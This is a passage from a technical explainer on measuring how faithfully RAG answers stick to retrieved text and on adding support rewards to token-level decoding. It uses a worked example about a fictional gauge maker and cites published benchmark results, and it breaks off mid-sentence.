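- Added clause: "The firm, which Ruth Tarnbrook founded, makes pressure gauges and dates from 1987."

A good scorer accepts the first and rejects the other two.

### Similarity to the passage

An *embedding model*, like the networks that Lewis and colleagues used for retrieval, gives texts about similar things vectors that point in similar directions. A similarity scorer embeds the passage as a and the sentence as b, and returns the cosine of the angle between them:

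similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A crude version that can be worked out by hand gives every word its own coordinate and counts how often the word occurs. The passage has 16 different words, each used once, so its vector has length √16 = 4. The supported sentence has nine words, all of them in the passage, and scores 9 / (4 × 3) = 0.75. The sentence with the changed year scores 0.67, and the one with the added clause scores 0.69. "The firm has 400 employees" is also supported but scores only 0.56 because it is short, so a threshold low enough to accept it also accepts both unsupported sentences.

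Embedding models capture the relation between "staff" and "employees", which word counts miss, but they still mostly measure topic. An invented biography of a computer scientist can therefore score close to a real one, because both are about computer science. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared what language models wrote about people with reference descriptions. Answers that showed real knowledge of the person had an average similarity of 0.88, and answers that did not had 0.80, but the scores overlapped so much that no threshold separated the two groups.

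Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, showed that how well detectors work depends heavily on the kind of error. Sinha first made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions. A detector that combined similarity with two related scores caught 96% of these with no false alarms. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model could catch 95% of subtler false answers written by ChatGPT, but only at a threshold that also flagged every faithful answer.

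### Entailment and its direction

A passage *entails* a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the passage is. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an everyday version of this test, in which a statement is faithful to a document if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

An entailment classifier takes the passage as the *premise* and the sentence as the *hypothesis*. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). A classifier that works well gives the supported sentence a high probability of entailment and the sentence with the changed year a high probability of contradiction. It classes the sentence with the added clause as neutral, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts the addition. If the reward is the probability of entailment, both unsupported sentences score near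 0. If the reward is the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, the sentence with the added clause still scores near 0, but the one with the changed year scores near −1.

The passage has to be the premise and the answer the hypothesis. A classifier with these inputs reversed would reject the supported sentence, which does not entail the passage because it leaves out Leeds and the 400 employees. It would also accept an answer that repeated the whole passage and then added that Ruth Tarnbrook founded the firm, because a text always entails any part of itself. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it cannot distinguish leaving something out from making something up.

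### Checking an answer one fact at a time

An answer of several sentences may be mostly right, and a single verdict on the whole gives little idea of where it goes wrong. *FActScore* (2023) describes a method that first has a language model split the answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The method then checks each fact against a knowledge source and returns the share that the source supports:

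f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of facts in y)

The supported Tarnbrook sentence contains two facts and scores 2/2. The version with the changed year scores 1/2. The version with the added clause contains a third fact, the invented founder, and scores 2/3. The invented founder lowers the score less than the wrong year does only because its sentence contains more supported facts. Adding that the firm is in Leeds would raise the score to 3/4, even though the invented founder would still be there. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states the assumptions behind the formula: every fact matters equally, there is no dispute about whether the source supports a given fact, and the source does not contradict itself. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer with very few facts, or a model that often declines to answer, can score well.

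Other methods reject the whole answer if one fact fails. HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combines atomic facts with an entailment classifier. It cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 overlapping chunks k, and gives each claim c the score

score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

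where each maximum runs over all 31 chunks. If any claim scores 0 or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean, which a single weak claim pulls down sharply.

On a set of news summaries, the same classifier caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries when it read the whole article and summary at once, and 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect, using Gemma 2 to split the summaries into claims, caught 96%, but only 64% of its flags were correct. Because HallDetect used both claims and chunks, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Splitting also introduces errors. A claim such as "It dates from 1987" may be separated from the text that explains what "it" refers to, and Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as the main source of false contradictions.

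Splitting seems to help most when the text is long. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test sets. Most of the claims were already single sentences, and the average scores of ten checkers changed by at most about half a point. By contrast, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a clear gain on whole news summaries. Its system, which asks several models about each part of a claim, caught 33 of 57 unfaithful summaries. One of those models caught 21 when it read each summary in one go.

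### Judges and reward models

A language model can also act as a judge. A prompt gives it the question, the retrieved text and the answer, and asks whether the text supports the answer. The score can be a verdict in words or a probability. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

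where the two probabilities on the right are those of the judge's next token. On the Tarnbrook sentences, a sound judge returns a high value for the first and low values for the other two.

A *reward model* takes the same input and returns a single number directly. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which one is better. The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

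P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward, and it adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. If the model gives the supported sentence 1.5 and the changed year −0.5, the formula implies a preference of 88%. Only the difference between rewards affects training, so a reward of 1.5 does not by itself mean that a sentence is supported.

| Scorer | Supported | Changed year | Added clause |
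|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, by word counts | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Entailment classifier, if it works well | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Share of supported facts | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Reward model, if it works well | highest | lower | lower |

Reward models trained on ordinary conversation often do badly with retrieved text. In an early test, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 45 of them on 1,485 pairs of answers. The best, a model with 70 billion parameters, chose the better answer 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower, 68.1%, on pairs that tested whether citations were precise. Four commercial language models had judged which answer in each pair was better, and their preferences correlated well with human ones (0.84).

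In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues got much better results from a small amount of relevant training data. They had several models answer questions using web documents, then built 4,000 training pairs from the responses. The preferred response was relevant and faithful to the documents if they contained the answer, and acknowledged the gap if a key document was missing. On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 pairs, their 24-billion-parameter model reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for the best existing reward model of the same kind. Training it without the retrieved text lowered its accuracy to about 57%, so most of the gain came from comparing answers with documents.

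The largest difference was on questions that the documents could not answer. Coman and colleagues' model preferred the correct refusal in 81.6% of those pairs, compared with 8% for Skywork, a popular general reward model with 8 billion parameters. If a model like Skywork were used during decoding, it would push the answer towards unsupported claims, such as naming a founder when the passage names none.

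Judges and reward models can also respond to features unrelated to support, such as the order and length of answers. *VERITYGATE* (2026) reports that one frontier model, asked to choose between two answers, picked the one shown first 83% of the time, although the experimenters had balanced the order. For this reason, ContextualJudgeBench presents each pair to judges in both orders and counts only consistent choices. Some rewards sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) warns that this can favour short answers, since every extra token adds a negative number.

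### How often scorers are wrong

A scorer can accept an unsupported statement or reject a supported one. Tests on individual claims measure how often each error happens. Preference tests don't, because a model can rank two answers correctly and still give both a high reward. The main collection of claim-level tests is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) compiled from existing datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. *MiniCheck* also trained a checker with 770 million parameters on synthetic errors generated by GPT-4, and the checker matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

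FaithLens, from December 2025, is a checker with 8 billion parameters that also explains its verdicts. Si and colleagues trained it partly by rewarding explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. On LLM-AggreFact and a harder set of claims that each need several pieces of evidence, it averaged 86.4 on macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, o3 82.1 and MiniCheck 80.7. FaithLens barely beat GPT-5.2, but checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

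Those figures come from a cleaned version of the tests. Even the newest systems score lower on the original LLM-AggreFact. In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, ran it on all 29,320 test claims. It reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The next five systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because the original data include ambiguous claims and wrong labels.

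Systems with similar averages make different mistakes:

| Scorer | Test | Unsupported claims or answers accepted | Supported claims or answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (Hobbs and Hinson) | LLM-AggreFact | 22.8% | 18.1% |
| One of its component models, alone | LLM-AggreFact | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | Claims from RAGTruth | 14.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Sinha) | ChatGPT answers | 33% | 7% |

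The rows are based on different material, so they can't be used to rank the scorers. Still, none of the four has low rates of both false acceptance and false rejection. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Mulakkayala and colleagues normally accepted a claim when P(support) was at least 0.5. At that setting, Qwen accepted 171 of 1,206 unsupported claims and rejected 1,549 supported ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false acceptances to 108 but increased false rejections to 2,217.

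False rejections can outnumber correct ones when most claims are supported. LLM-AggreFact includes 16,371 claims from RAGTruth, of which only 1,269 are unsupported. GauntletScore correctly rejected about 1,150 of these but also rejected about 2,280 supported claims, so roughly two in three of its rejections were wrong. A decoder that dropped every claim GauntletScore rejected would remove many supported claims along with the unsupported ones.

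### Errors that persist

Small changes to copied text are among the hardest errors to catch. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers and grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. When an unsupported claim shared most of its wording with the source, as the claim with the changed year does, the checkers caught it only about half the time in summaries and long answers. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that were worded differently from the source. A reward from such a checker would favour copied text, even if a detail had been changed.

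Hobbs and Hinson report that their system caught errors in news summaries that a single model missed. These were mostly wrong times or quantities, two sides swapped, or a writer whom the article never named. A program could compare the numbers in a claim with those in the source, and VERITYGATE includes such a check. But a claim can be supported even when its numbers differ from the source's. For example, "founded nearly 40 years ago" may be a fair statement about a firm that dates from 1987. In the test, GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

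Some claims are supported only by several passages together. Suppose a second passage says that Calder Valves is two years older than Tarnbrook Instruments. The two passages together entail that Calder Valves dates from 1985, but neither does alone. A scorer that checks one passage at a time and keeps the best result will reject the claim. Godbole and Jia had one checker read long documents in pieces of 500 tokens. When a claim's wording matched the full document better than any single piece, the checker switched from accepting the claim to rejecting it more than 10% of the time in 8 of 11 datasets. Reading all the text at once avoids this, but the checker must still connect the facts. On the test that requires several pieces of evidence, FaithLens scored 82.9 and MiniCheck 74.9, each below its own average.

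Plausible errors also weaken scorers that otherwise do well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, filtered claims from biographies and found that an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters worked about as well as much larger language models, using roughly a thirtieth of the computation per call. When they had GPT-5-nano replace some true claims with false ones like those it might produce itself, filtering became much less reliable with both entailment classifiers and language models. Entailment classifiers did worse in Sinha's tests, where a pair of them, set to catch 93% of ChatGPT's false answers, wrongly flagged 57% of the faithful ones. The small classifiers need little enough computation to be called many times while a model writes, but their accuracy on one kind of error is a poor guide to their accuracy on another. They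 are also designed to judge complete statements, whereas a decoder often has to choose in the middle of one.

### When one scorer both steers and grades

If researchers grade a system with the same scorer that the system used to choose its text, the grade won't reflect the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a system's claims are unsupported and the system deletes every claim that GauntletScore rejects. At the average rates in the table, 22.8% of the unsupported claims and 81.9% of the supported ones remain. Unsupported claims then make up about 3% of the remaining claims, down from 10%, but grading with GauntletScore would give a figure of 0%. A decoder that searches widely for high-scoring text can make this gap larger, because it is more likely to find sentences that the scorer wrongly accepts.

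Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much results depend on the choice of judge. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to find unsupported claims in 916 answers, deleted those claims, and had three models judge the results. The share of answers judged to contain hallucinations fell by 39 percentage points with Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge, 26 with Llama-3.1-70B, and 4 with Gemma-2-27B. Gemma labeled nearly every answer hallucinated both before and after the deletions, so its small figure partly reflects poor judging. With all three judges, deleting the claims reduced errors more than rewriting them, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the size of any gain.

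The model that judges faithfulness can also have another role in the same experiment. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and graded their faithfulness, which the paper lists as a limitation. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), the same judge supplied the reward during training and the faithfulness score afterwards, though the researchers also compared its judgments with human ones.

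Testing whether a judge agrees with itself is no substitute for comparing its labels with human judgements. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, had o3-mini label pairs of answers to train a reward model. When they showed o3-mini its earlier judgements and asked it to reconsider, it kept 97% of them, but human annotators agreed with only 81% of its labels.

Using a second judge helps, but it can change the conclusion. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared two models on 30 questions that the supplied text answered only in part. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than the other model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference disappeared. The paper attributes most of the change to Haiku's general leniency, since Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers. Godbole and Jia found a similar problem on a larger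 scale. Two checkers with nearly equal accuracy often flagged different claims, and one was wrong about whether two systems really differed in 20% of comparisons, the other in 26%. A small measured gain in faithfulness from a new decoding method could therefore come from the judge alone, unless human labels on a sample of the same outputs confirm it.

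## Adding a support reward to each next-token choice

The most direct way to use a scorer during decoding is to adjust the logits at every step. The base model computes its logits as usual, and the decoder takes the few tokens with the highest ones as candidates. It attaches each candidate to the end of the answer so far and passes the result to the scorer, which compares it with the retrieved text and returns a reward. The decoder then computes

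new logit = model logit + reward weight × reward

for each candidate. It applies softmax to the new logits, picks a token by sampling or by taking the most probable one, and repeats the procedure at the next position.

Since adding to a logit multiplies a token's odds, the effect on any two candidates A and B is

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(w × (r_A − r_B))

where w is the reward weight and r the reward. Only the difference between rewards matters, so a scorer that gives every candidate the same reward changes nothing, however high the reward is. The weight also means little by itself. A weight of 100 has a small effect if the rewards differ by 0.001, and a weight of 1 has a huge effect if they differ by 15.

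### A worked example

Suppose a model's input includes the Tarnbrook passage, which gives the year as 1987, and the model has written "The firm dates from". This time the wrong year, "1985", has a logit of 2.6, while "1987" has a logit of 2.0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose "1987" with a probability of 35%, and greedy decoding would choose "1985".

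A similarity scorer might give the sentence with the right year 0.90 and the sentence with the wrong year 0.85, because they differ by only one word. At a weight of 2, the new logits are 3.8 for "1987" and 4.3 for "1985". The probability of "1987" rises to only 38%, so greedy decoding still writes "1985". The weight would have to exceed 12 for greedy decoding to write "1987".

Even assuming a gap of 0.05 in the right direction may be optimistic. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details. The models averaged 54% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers, which is how most years are written.

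An entailment classifier that takes the passage as the premise can clearly separate the two years. Suppose the decoder adds 5 to a year's logit for entailment and subtracts 10 for contradiction. The new logits are 7.0 for the supported year and −7.4 for "1985", so the probability of "1985" is less than one in a million.

| Reward | For "1987" | For "1985" | Amount added to the lead of "1987" | Probability of "1987" |
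|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 35% |
| Similarity, weight 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Entailment, weight 1 | +5 | −10 | 15 | over 99.99% |

A large reward has just as strong an effect when the scorer is wrong. If the classifier labeled the correct sentence a contradiction and the incorrect one neutral, the probability of "1987" would fall to about 1 in 40,000. Strengthening the reward therefore shifts the main source of errors in the answer from the base model to the scorer.

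Chen and colleagues' measurements indicate roughly how strong a reward needs to be. In the RAGTruth errors that persisted when their models continued the text, the wrong token typically led by about 5.4. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so a cosine reward with a weight of 2 can shift a lead by at most 4, and usually shifts it by far less. It can change the choice between nearly tied tokens but cannot correct a typical error of this kind, whereas the entailment reward in the example could.

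### Where the rule comes from

Researchers first developed this kind of decoding to control the style and topic of a text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derived it from Bayes' rule. They wanted the probability of the next token given that the finished text will have some attribute a, such as being formal:

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) · P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The last factor is the base model's ordinary prediction. The other is the probability that a text beginning with these tokens will have the attribute, which a small classifier can estimate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the reward is log P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) and the reward weight is 1.

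The same derivation works if the attribute is "the retrieved text supports the finished answer". If a classifier put the probability of support at 90% after "1987" and 10% after "1985", the odds of "1987" would rise ninefold and its probability would go from 35% to 83%. With a perfectly accurate classifier, a weight of 1 gives the base model's distribution over supported answers. A higher weight favors support more strongly than that, which is why Yang and Klein did not use one in their poetry experiments.

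In those experiments, the program had to complete 154 of Shakespeare's couplets with a line that fit the meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. The base model never succeeded. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaces the log-probability with a reward between 0 and 1 and an adjustable weight. It also reduces the computation needed for scoring. The reward model processes text from left to right and stores its calculations, so it only has to process one new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates, a small reward model added about 3% to the computation of a Llama model with 65 billion parameters. For GPT-2 Large, a much smaller base model, the reward raised total computation to 3.4 times the original amount.

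In their tests on toxic language, GPT-2 Large without a reward produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 25.7% of prompts. This share fell to 7.6% at a weight of 10 and to 0.1% at a weight of 300. Higher weights also raised perplexity, a sign of less natural writing. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, and it rose from 11.3 without a reward to 12.5 at a weight of 10 and 20.0 at a weight of 300.

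*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used a standard reward model trained on human preferences between complete answers. With ten candidate tokens at each step and a reward weight of 1.5, it raised the average reward of a Llama model's replies by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model chose the tokens and graded the replies, so the gain may partly reflect the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the ARGS reply better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons.

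The average reward rose with the weight up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately but lead to worse text later. The reward model was also trained only on complete answers, and Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such models can give arbitrary scores to unfinished answers. ARGS remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates and weights of 0.5 to 1.

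None of these three methods measured support. Lango and Dušek (2023) came closer in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, using a small model that turned database entries into sentences. They trained a classifier, or critic, to tell whether the text so far matched the data, and added 0.25 times the logarithm of the critic's probability of a match to the score of each of the five most likely tokens. Five annotators graded outputs for 100 entries without knowing which system had written them. The share with major hallucinations, meaning facts absent from the data, fell from 40% to 30% with the simplest critic. The share with minor ones, mostly misspelled names, hardly changed.

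### Years that span several tokens

The worked example treats a year as one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "2024" may take one to four tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer that splits off the first three digits would turn "1987" into "198" and "7", and "1985" into "198" and "5".

Both years begin with the candidate "198", so at the first step the scorer has to judge "The firm dates from 198". If it returns neutral, the decoder writes "198", and the scorer can compare the complete years at the next step, as before. But a classifier could reasonably call the fragment a contradiction, because read literally it puts the firm's founding in the second century. Suppose "198" has a logit of 4 and the only other candidate is "the", as in "the 1980s", with a logit of 1. A penalty of 10 would cut the probability of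 "198" from 95% to about 0.1%, even though it is the first part of the right year.

The problem is more serious when the wrong year is 1978. The two years then diverge at the first token, "198" or "197", when the scorer has only a fragment of each. If it scores both fragments as neutral, or both as contradictory, the rewards cancel and the base model's ranking of the two is unchanged. Once the decoder has written "197", every final digit gives a wrong year, and the scorer will reject all ten equally at the next step.

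A classifier like the one in FUDGE could avoid this because, unlike an ordinary entailment classifier, it is trained to estimate how a text will end. It might learn that "198" can still become 1987 but "197" cannot.

The base model and the scorer may also split text into tokens differently. Deng and Raffel found that their method removed less toxicity from Llama models than from GPT-2 Large. They suggest that the mismatch between Llama's tokens and those of their GPT-2 reward model distorted the scores.

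### When the right token is not a candidate

A reward can promote a token only if the decoder scores that token. Scoring all of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary at every step would be far too slow, so every method described here scores only a shortlist.

Suppose the shortlist has four places and the model's most probable tokens are "1985", "1978", "1986" and "1984", with "1987" a close fifth. An accurate entailment classifier would subtract 10 from the score of each shortlisted token. Because the penalties are equal, they cancel, and the decoder writes "1985", as it would without a scorer. If "the" had taken fourth place instead, it would not have been penalised, and the answer might have continued with "the 1980s", which is vaguer but supported.

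Decoders also differ in how they treat tokens outside the shortlist. Deng and Raffel exclude them. If a decoder kept them at their original logits, "1987" would win in the first case, but only because it received no penalty, and an unrelated word could win for the same reason.

A longer shortlist reduces the problem but also lets in less natural words. In a test on keeping text on topic, Yang and Klein counted the related words in each output that the program had not been given. The average was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the benefit was levelling off. At a weight of 300, Deng and Raffel measured a perplexity of 20.0 with 20 candidates and 32.8 with 50, with the same average toxicity.

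Lango and Dušek list as a limitation that their method can choose only from the base model's likely tokens, yet increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 15 made little difference to their results. The low weight may explain this, since a longer shortlist helps only if the reward is strong enough to lift tokens from the bottom of it to the top. Even if the critic's probability rose from 1% to 99%, a weight of 0.25 would add only about 1.1 to a token's score, too little to move most tokens from tenth place to first.

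### Knowledge-Guided Decoding

Burapacheep, one of the researchers behind ARGS, tested the rule directly on RAG in a 2024 Stanford course project, *Enhancing Factuality in Language Models through Knowledge-Guided Decoding*. Knowledge-guided decoding (KGD) splits the source documents into 500-character excerpts and retrieves the three most similar to the question. The base model receives the question and these excerpts. At each step, KGD takes the four tokens with the highest logits, compares each resulting text with all three excerpts, adds the weighted reward and samples the next token.

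Burapacheep tried three rewards:

- The *similarity* reward is the highest cosine similarity between the candidate text and any excerpt, with a weight of 2.
- The *entailment* reward is +5 if a classifier finds entailment with any excerpt, −10 if it finds a contradiction, and 0 otherwise.
- The *combined* reward is the same as the entailment reward, except that 1.5 times the similarity replaces the 0.

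The entailment reward needs 12 classifier calls for each token, or about 1,200 for a biography of 100 tokens.

The first experiment used two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Both datasets supply documents that contain the answer. Each method produced four outputs of up to 16 tokens, and a question counted as correct if the reference answer appeared in any of them. The baselines were ordinary greedy decoding, beam search (which keeps the four most probable partial answers at each step), and contrastive search (which discourages repetition). The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with retrieved text.

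| Model and questions | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | KGD, similarity | KGD, entailment | KGD, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 66.8 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 39.9 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 63.1 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 34.3 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

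KGD beat the best baseline in all four rows, by 2.2 to 7.4 points. Retrieval itself made a bigger difference on Natural Questions, where no method without documents scored above 25.5%.

In the second experiment, Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, wrote short biographies of 20 people. Burapacheep graded them with FActScore, the percentage of atomic facts that the reference text supports. Contrastive search, the only baseline, scored 67.49. KGD scored 73.52 with the similarity reward, 68.15 with the entailment reward and 73.66 with the combined reward. The biographies contained about 16 facts each with the combined reward and 16.2 with contrastive search, so KGD did not score higher by stating far fewer facts.

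As in ARGS, a higher weight helped only up to a point. With the similarity reward, the biographies improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2 and got slightly worse at much higher weights. Accuracy on the short questions also dropped slightly at a weight of 10.

### How much the reward contributed

The scoring of the short questions favours KGD for a reason unrelated to the reward. KGD samples its tokens, so its four outputs can differ, while greedy decoding and contrastive search produce the same output every time. A method with a 40% chance of being right on each independent attempt will be right at least once in four tries 87% of the time. Real samples resemble each other, so the advantage would be smaller, but it could easily account for a few points. A fair baseline would draw four samples with the reward weight set to 0, but the experiment did not include one.

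Comparing the three rewards avoids part of this problem, because all of them used sampling. On TriviaQA with the older Llama model, the entailment reward scored 5.8 points higher than the similarity reward, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered. The metric still leaves some doubt, because a penalty that removes the model's most likely token can spread probability over the others, making the four outputs more varied and a correct answer by chance more likely. The metric also checks only whether the reference answer appears, so an output can pass even if it includes an unsupported fact or the answer came from the model's stored knowledge.

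The biographies are a better test of unsupported facts, but there were only twenty, with 16 facts each, or about 320 facts per method. If the facts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 3.6 points, so the gain of 6.2 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in ten. The estimate is even less certain if facts in the same biography are not independent, which is likely, since a model that gets a person's career wrong will get several facts wrong together.

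Burapacheep also tested the combined reward with every pairing of five entailment bonuses and five contradiction penalties. The 25 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 with no visible pattern, and averaged 0.67, about the same as contrastive search. The headline result of 73.66 was the best of the 25. With scores that vary this much, the best would probably look good even if the reward had no effect.

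The evidence for the similarity reward is somewhat stronger, because its score of 73.52 does not depend on that grid. But Burapacheep chose the reward's weight after seeing how different weights performed, and the test again used only 20 biographies. Together, the results make it plausible that a support reward can improve an answer token by token, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the improvement.

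### Invented dates in a biography

One printed example shows how a similarity reward can fail. According to the retrieved excerpts, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, a Mexican drug trafficker, co-founded the Guadalajara Cartel in the 1980s and was arrested in 1989. With the similarity reward, Gemma wrote that he was born in 1936, joined the Sinaloa cartel in 1959, was arrested in 1966 and 1973, and left prison in 1975. None of those years appears in the excerpts. The baseline's biography was much shorter and had one unsupported year, 1981.

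Burapacheep concludes that the reward does not directly enforce accurate dates. Most of these dates are additions, since the excerpts do not describe that part of his life. A sentence about an arrest for drug trafficking is close in topic to the excerpts whatever year it contains, so the similarity reward does little to prevent the decoder from generating it.

The other two rewards produced near-copies of the source. With the entailment reward, at a higher bonus than in the main experiment, the biography was a single sentence taken almost word for word from one excerpt. With the combined reward, the biography closely followed another excerpt, which breaks off midway through a murdered agent's name. Gemma completed the name correctly, presumably from stored knowledge, and then added a 15-year prison sentence that the excerpt does not mention.

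The entailment reward has a flaw that would allow such additions. In Burapacheep's definition, the bonus goes to text that entails an excerpt, whereas a test of support should check whether the excerpt entails the text. Text that copies an excerpt and adds an invented fact would therefore earn the full bonus. The penalty for contradiction still makes sense, because contradiction is the same in both directions, so the reward mainly discourages contradictions and never penalises an addition.

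The published algorithm also puts the excerpts at the start of the text it scores. If the program did this, every candidate would contain the excerpts and therefore entail them. An accurate classifier would then give all four candidates the same bonus, so the reward would not affect the choice between them. Since the entailment reward did change the results, the program probably scored a shorter text than the algorithm describes, or the classifier made many errors. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to find out which happened.

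### A larger test with a better-matched scorer

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, ran a much larger experiment on news summaries. This is a different task from answering questions with RAG, but the aim is the same, as the summary should state only what the article supports. They trained an entailment model with 1 billion parameters to judge unfinished text, with the article as the premise. If p is the probability of entailment after adding a candidate token, their rule is

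new logit = model logit + λ · log(p / (1 − p)), if p is below 0.5

where λ is the reward weight. At p = 0.1 the logarithm is −2.2, and it becomes more negative as p falls. Candidates with p above 0.5 keep their original logits, so the method discourages text that looks unsupported without favouring one supported wording over another. The entailment model gives only two verdicts, entailed or not, so it is meant to penalise additions as well as contradictions.

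They summarised 2,500 articles from each of two datasets, XSum and CNN/DM, with three Llama models. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker that was not used during decoding, then classified each sentence as supported or unsupported. The table gives the average percentage of supported sentences.

| Base model | XSum, ordinary | XSum, with penalty | CNN/DM, ordinary | CNN/DM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
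| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

The standard errors are at most 0.6 points, so these gains are well beyond chance. In every row, the penalty removed between 24% and 30% of the unsupported sentences. The gains in percentage points are smaller for the larger models mainly because those models made fewer errors without the penalty. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, improved less. The penalty removed 16% of its unsupported sentences on XSum and 20% on CNN/DM.

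GPT-4.1 also rated the summaries as more faithful at every model size, which makes it less likely that the gains come from a weakness shared by the scorer and the checker. Measures of fluency and overlap with human summaries changed little. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 times as long to write a summary, and the smallest model up to 2.9 times as long.

Roughly three-quarters of the unsupported sentences remained, and the experiment relied on automatic graders and small open models. Harary and colleagues also note that their method cannot work with commercial models whose providers do not expose the logits.

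Two methods need even more access, because they take the reward from the base model's internal vectors. *Token-Guard* (2026) uses these vectors to compute a hallucination score for each candidate token. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the vectors whether a candidate is factual, then adds a bonus or a penalty to the candidate's score. These rewards don't require running a separate entailment model at every step, but they depend on how well the vectors reflect the evidence.

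## Judging and searching over unfinished sentences

The Tarnbrook passage supports "The firm dates from 1987", but it neither supports nor contradicts "The firm was". To choose between unfinished texts, or *prefixes*, a decoder must predict how well supported the model's finished answer will be.

Suppose the model has written "The firm" and only two tokens can follow, "was" with a probability of 60% and "makes" with 40%. After "was", 80% of the model's completions name Ruth Tarnbrook as the founder, which the passage does not do, and the other 20% give only the year 1987. After "makes", 90% of the completions correctly mention pressure gauges and 10% add an invented product. An answer that begins "The firm makes" is therefore four and a half times as likely to be supported, but running an entailment classifier on the two prefixes gives no basis for preferring either.

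### The ideal weight for a token

The ideal forecast follows from a rule about finished answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes the complete answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and w the reward weight. Reward-guided decoding would ideally produce each answer with a probability proportional to

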